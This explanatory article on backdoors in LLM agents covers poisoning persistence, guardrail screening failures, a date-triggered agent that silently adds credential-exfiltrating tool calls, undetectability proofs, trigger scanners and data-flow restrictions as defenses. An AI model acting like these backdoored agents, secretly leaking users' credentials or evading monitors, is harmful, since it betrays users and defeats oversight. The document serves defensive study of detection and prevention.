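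The researchers then tried to remove backdoors by training the agents further on clean data. The backdoors still worked in more than 90% of τ-bench tests and in all the tests on WebArena, a set of web-browsing tasks. Those models' original training data was heavily poisoned (50% and 25%), which may have made the backdoors unusually persistent. But reinforcement learning on clean tasks also failed to remove a backdoor from a model trained on 5% poisoned data. It raised task success from 35.4% to about 45%, while the backdoor's success rate stayed near 99.7%.

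Screening the training data with guardrail models helped little. When the attacker supplied poisoned runs directly, none of the four models tested caught more than 7.8% of them. The model that reached 7.8% also flagged 51.8% of the harmless τ-bench runs, because these customer-service tasks contain addresses and card numbers. One model, AprielGuard, did better when the poison came from web pages with instructions injected into their HTML, which can be hidden from human visitors. It caught 69.3% of the poisoned samples with no false alarms, but enough remained to create a working backdoor.

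Once the trigger appears, the backdoor leaves a record because the agent has to act. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) describes SilentCall, an experiment with agents that behave correctly until the system date reaches a chosen year. In at least 99.6% of triggered requests, the agents then add a tool call that sends out credentials, without telling the user. Standard alignment benchmarks missed the backdoor, but monitoring the tool calls could catch it.

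Whether a monitor catches a backdoor depends partly on what it checks. In *Malice in Agentland*, two guardrail models inspected the agent's inputs and actions while it ran, but the backdoors from poisoned environments still worked in all the τ-bench tests and at least 84% of the WebArena ones. A rule that allows data to go only to approved destinations would not depend on recognising the trigger or judging whether a tool call looks malicious, but it would miss a backdoor that sends data through an approved destination.

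### What the proofs of undetectability cover

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some backdoors are undetectable under specific conditions. They consider a company that pays an untrusted firm to train a classifier, such as one that decides on loan applications. The firm keeps a secret key that lets it change any application slightly so that the classifier gives the answer the firm wants.

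| What the detector can access | Models covered | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier's answers to chosen inputs | Any classifier | One-way functions exist |
| The complete classifier and its training data | One-hidden-layer cosine networks with random features | Certain lattice problems are hard in the worst case |
| The complete classifier and its training data | One-hidden-layer ReLU networks with random features | A version of sparse principal component analysis is hard |

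Much of modern cryptography depends on one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. The construction in the top row adds a check for a digital signature hidden in the input, and a valid signature activates the backdoor. Nobody can feasibly create a valid signature without the key, so even a very long series of tests won't find an input that activates the backdoor. Someone who can inspect the classifier might notice the signature check, and Goldwasser and colleagues don't claim that the backdoor is hidden from such a person.

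Inspection does not reveal the other two constructions. The attacker runs the normal training algorithm on the normal data but replaces the algorithm's random numbers with ones that contain a hidden pattern. Telling these from ordinary random numbers would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible.

"Undetectable" here therefore means that no detector can find the altered numbers in a reasonable time, if the assumptions are true. The numbers do differ statistically from ordinary ones, so the total variation limit alone would not rule out detection. The proofs for full inspection cover only two simple kinds of network. They do not show that such a backdoor exists in a language model after ordinary training, or that it would survive that training.

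*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves a limit on attackers who install a backdoor only through the labels of poisoned training examples. If the backdoor works, the training procedure has learned to recognise triggers from *m* labelled examples. A defender who knows the procedure and has *m* such examples can run it too and get a model that recognises triggers about as accurately. If the trigger rule is too hard to learn, the attacker can't install the backdoor this way.

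In Kaneko's experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the attacker's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the secret rule rose together when the rule was easy to learn. Both stayed at chance when the rule was cryptographically hard.

The result does not contradict Goldwasser and colleagues, whose attacker changes the random numbers or the classifier itself. It also does not offer a way to discover a backdoor, because the defender needs labelled examples of the trigger, and a company that has just downloaded a model has none. If examples become available after an attack, the company could use them to recognise variants of the trigger.

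### Searching released weights for triggers

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner developed at Microsoft that looks for triggers without being given any examples. The scanner exploits the tendency of many backdoored models to memorise their poisoned training examples more strongly than clean ones.

1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally precedes a user's message, and generates text with 510 different settings. A backdoored model often repeats poisoned examples, including the trigger.
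2. The scanner groups similar outputs and extracts the strings that recur in the largest group.
3. It puts pieces of these strings in front of ordinary prompts and measures how the model reacts. With a real trigger, the rest of the prompt gives the trigger little attention, the output becomes less varied, and it differs from the output without the trigger.
4. It ranks the candidates by these signs.

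The scanner doesn't need to recover the exact trigger. In the smallest model that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested with partial triggers, one token from a five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. Larger models also responded to partial triggers, though some did so less often.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models (87.8%) with backdoors that produce a fixed output and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the true false-positive rate could be as high as 21% at 95% confidence. For backdoors that make a model write insecure code, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger in most of the six models tested.

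Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) acknowledges that its scanner works best on backdoors that produce fixed outputs and may miss other types. The scanner also needs the model's files, so a company that uses a model through an API can't run it. Neither of the two test tasks involved tool calls. An attacker could also train a model not to react to phrases that nearly match the trigger, which would remove one of the clues the scanner uses.

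A scan that doesn't find a working trigger can still help an investigator decide which phrases to examine further. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes another method, applied to a model whose trigger was a marker containing the word "deployment". The method ranked a group of deployment-related phrases first, although none of them set off the backdoor.

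### No clean baseline

Some detectors fail because the company has no reliable example of normal behaviour. Suppose a share *c* of the runs in a baseline already contains the attack. The baseline is then a mixture, *P*′ = (1 − *c*)*P* + *cQ*, and

TV(*P*′, *Q*) = (1 − *c*) TV(*P*, *Q*)

If a tenth of the baseline runs contain the attack, the largest possible gap between the true-positive and false-positive rates shrinks by a tenth. If all of them do, the gap is 0. This happens when a component was malicious from its first version, because the company has only ever recorded its malicious behaviour.

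An unsuitable baseline can also make normal behaviour look like an attack. *Malice in Agentland* tested Watch the Weights, a detector that compares a fine-tuned model's weights with those of the original model to find the main directions in which they changed. The detector then checks whether the model's activations align unusually strongly with those directions during a task, using clean tasks to set the normal range.

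Watch the Weights caught every attack in both test environments, but it also flagged 97% of the harmless τ-bench tasks and all the harmless WebArena ones. On τ-bench, the clean calibration examples were mostly general tool-calling tasks, so ordinary airline bookings looked abnormal. This mismatch is a less convincing explanation for WebArena, where the calibration tasks came from the same environment. The detector may also be too sensitive to small differences between harmless tasks.

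The best response is to check the agent against a reference that doesn't depend on its past behaviour. A supplier's confirmed account number is valid evidence even if every recorded payment went to a thief. A company can also compare a component with its source code or run the same task through an independently built component. If two PDF readers extract different account numbers from the same bill, at least one of them is wrong. This comparison fails if both readers use the same compromised package.

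### Undetectable in principle and undetectable with present records

Most of these attacks are undetectable only because of which records a company uses. A list of tool names won't reveal a forged account number, but comparing the number with the supplier file will. Memory poisoning is easier to detect when each memory is stored with its source. A thief who uses a valid credential and follows the agent's usual pattern may pass the bank's checks, but the agent's log will have no call that matches the payment.

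An attack is undetectable in principle when every record available to a company has the same distribution with and without the attack. This could happen if a clerk asks an invoice agent to pay a new supplier and a thief has changed the account number on the only copy of the bill. Neither the agent nor the bank has another account number to compare it with. The company could still phone the supplier on an independently confirmed number and get a new record that would reveal the theft. The label "undetectable in principle" should therefore always come with a statement of which records the detector has.

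The backdoors in Goldwasser and colleagues' proofs are undetectable for a different reason. Even if the company has the complete model and the evidence is in it, no feasible computation can find that evidence. Collecting more records of the same kind wouldn't help. The company might detect the backdoor once it acts, but by then an irreversible payment may have gone through.

### Restricting what untrusted data can influence

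When normal and attacked runs look alike, prevention has a decisive advantage, because it doesn't have to tell them apart. A company can require the payee's account to come from the supplier file, whatever the bill contains. For any two bills *b* and *b*′ from the same supplier, the payment program then guarantees

account(*b*) = account(*b*′)

If payments go only to accounts in the supplier file, a thief who changes the account number in a bill can't redirect the money. This guarantee does not depend on the wording of the attack, the number of earlier attacks or a threshold. But it requires the supplier file to be correct, so a person has to confirm new entries through a separate channel.

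Applying such restrictions everywhere makes the agent complete fewer harmless tasks. In Choi and colleagues' tests, the strict version of CaMeL stopped every data injection, but the share of harmless tasks completed fell from 86.5% to 36.5%. The normal version let 23.1% of the attacks through because a programming error caused data to lose its labels. AgentArmor's similar rules reduced task completion by only about one percentage point with GPT-4o, but that test predates these data injections.

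A company can preserve more of an agent's usefulness by restricting only the details that make an action dangerous. The invoice agent can summarise a bill and copy its reference number, as long as the payee can't be taken from the bill or any memory derived from it. An email agent could quote a stranger's message but not take a new recipient for confidential files from it. Someone has to identify these details for each tool, and attacks can succeed when the rules leave gaps, as 22.2% did against Progent.

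If a model may contain a backdoor, the restriction has to operate outside the model, since it might ignore any rule in its instructions. A payment service that accepts only confirmed accounts will refuse any other account even if the backdoor is active. The model could still pay the wrong supplier or the wrong amount, so the service should also match each payment to a purchase order that the agent cannot edit.
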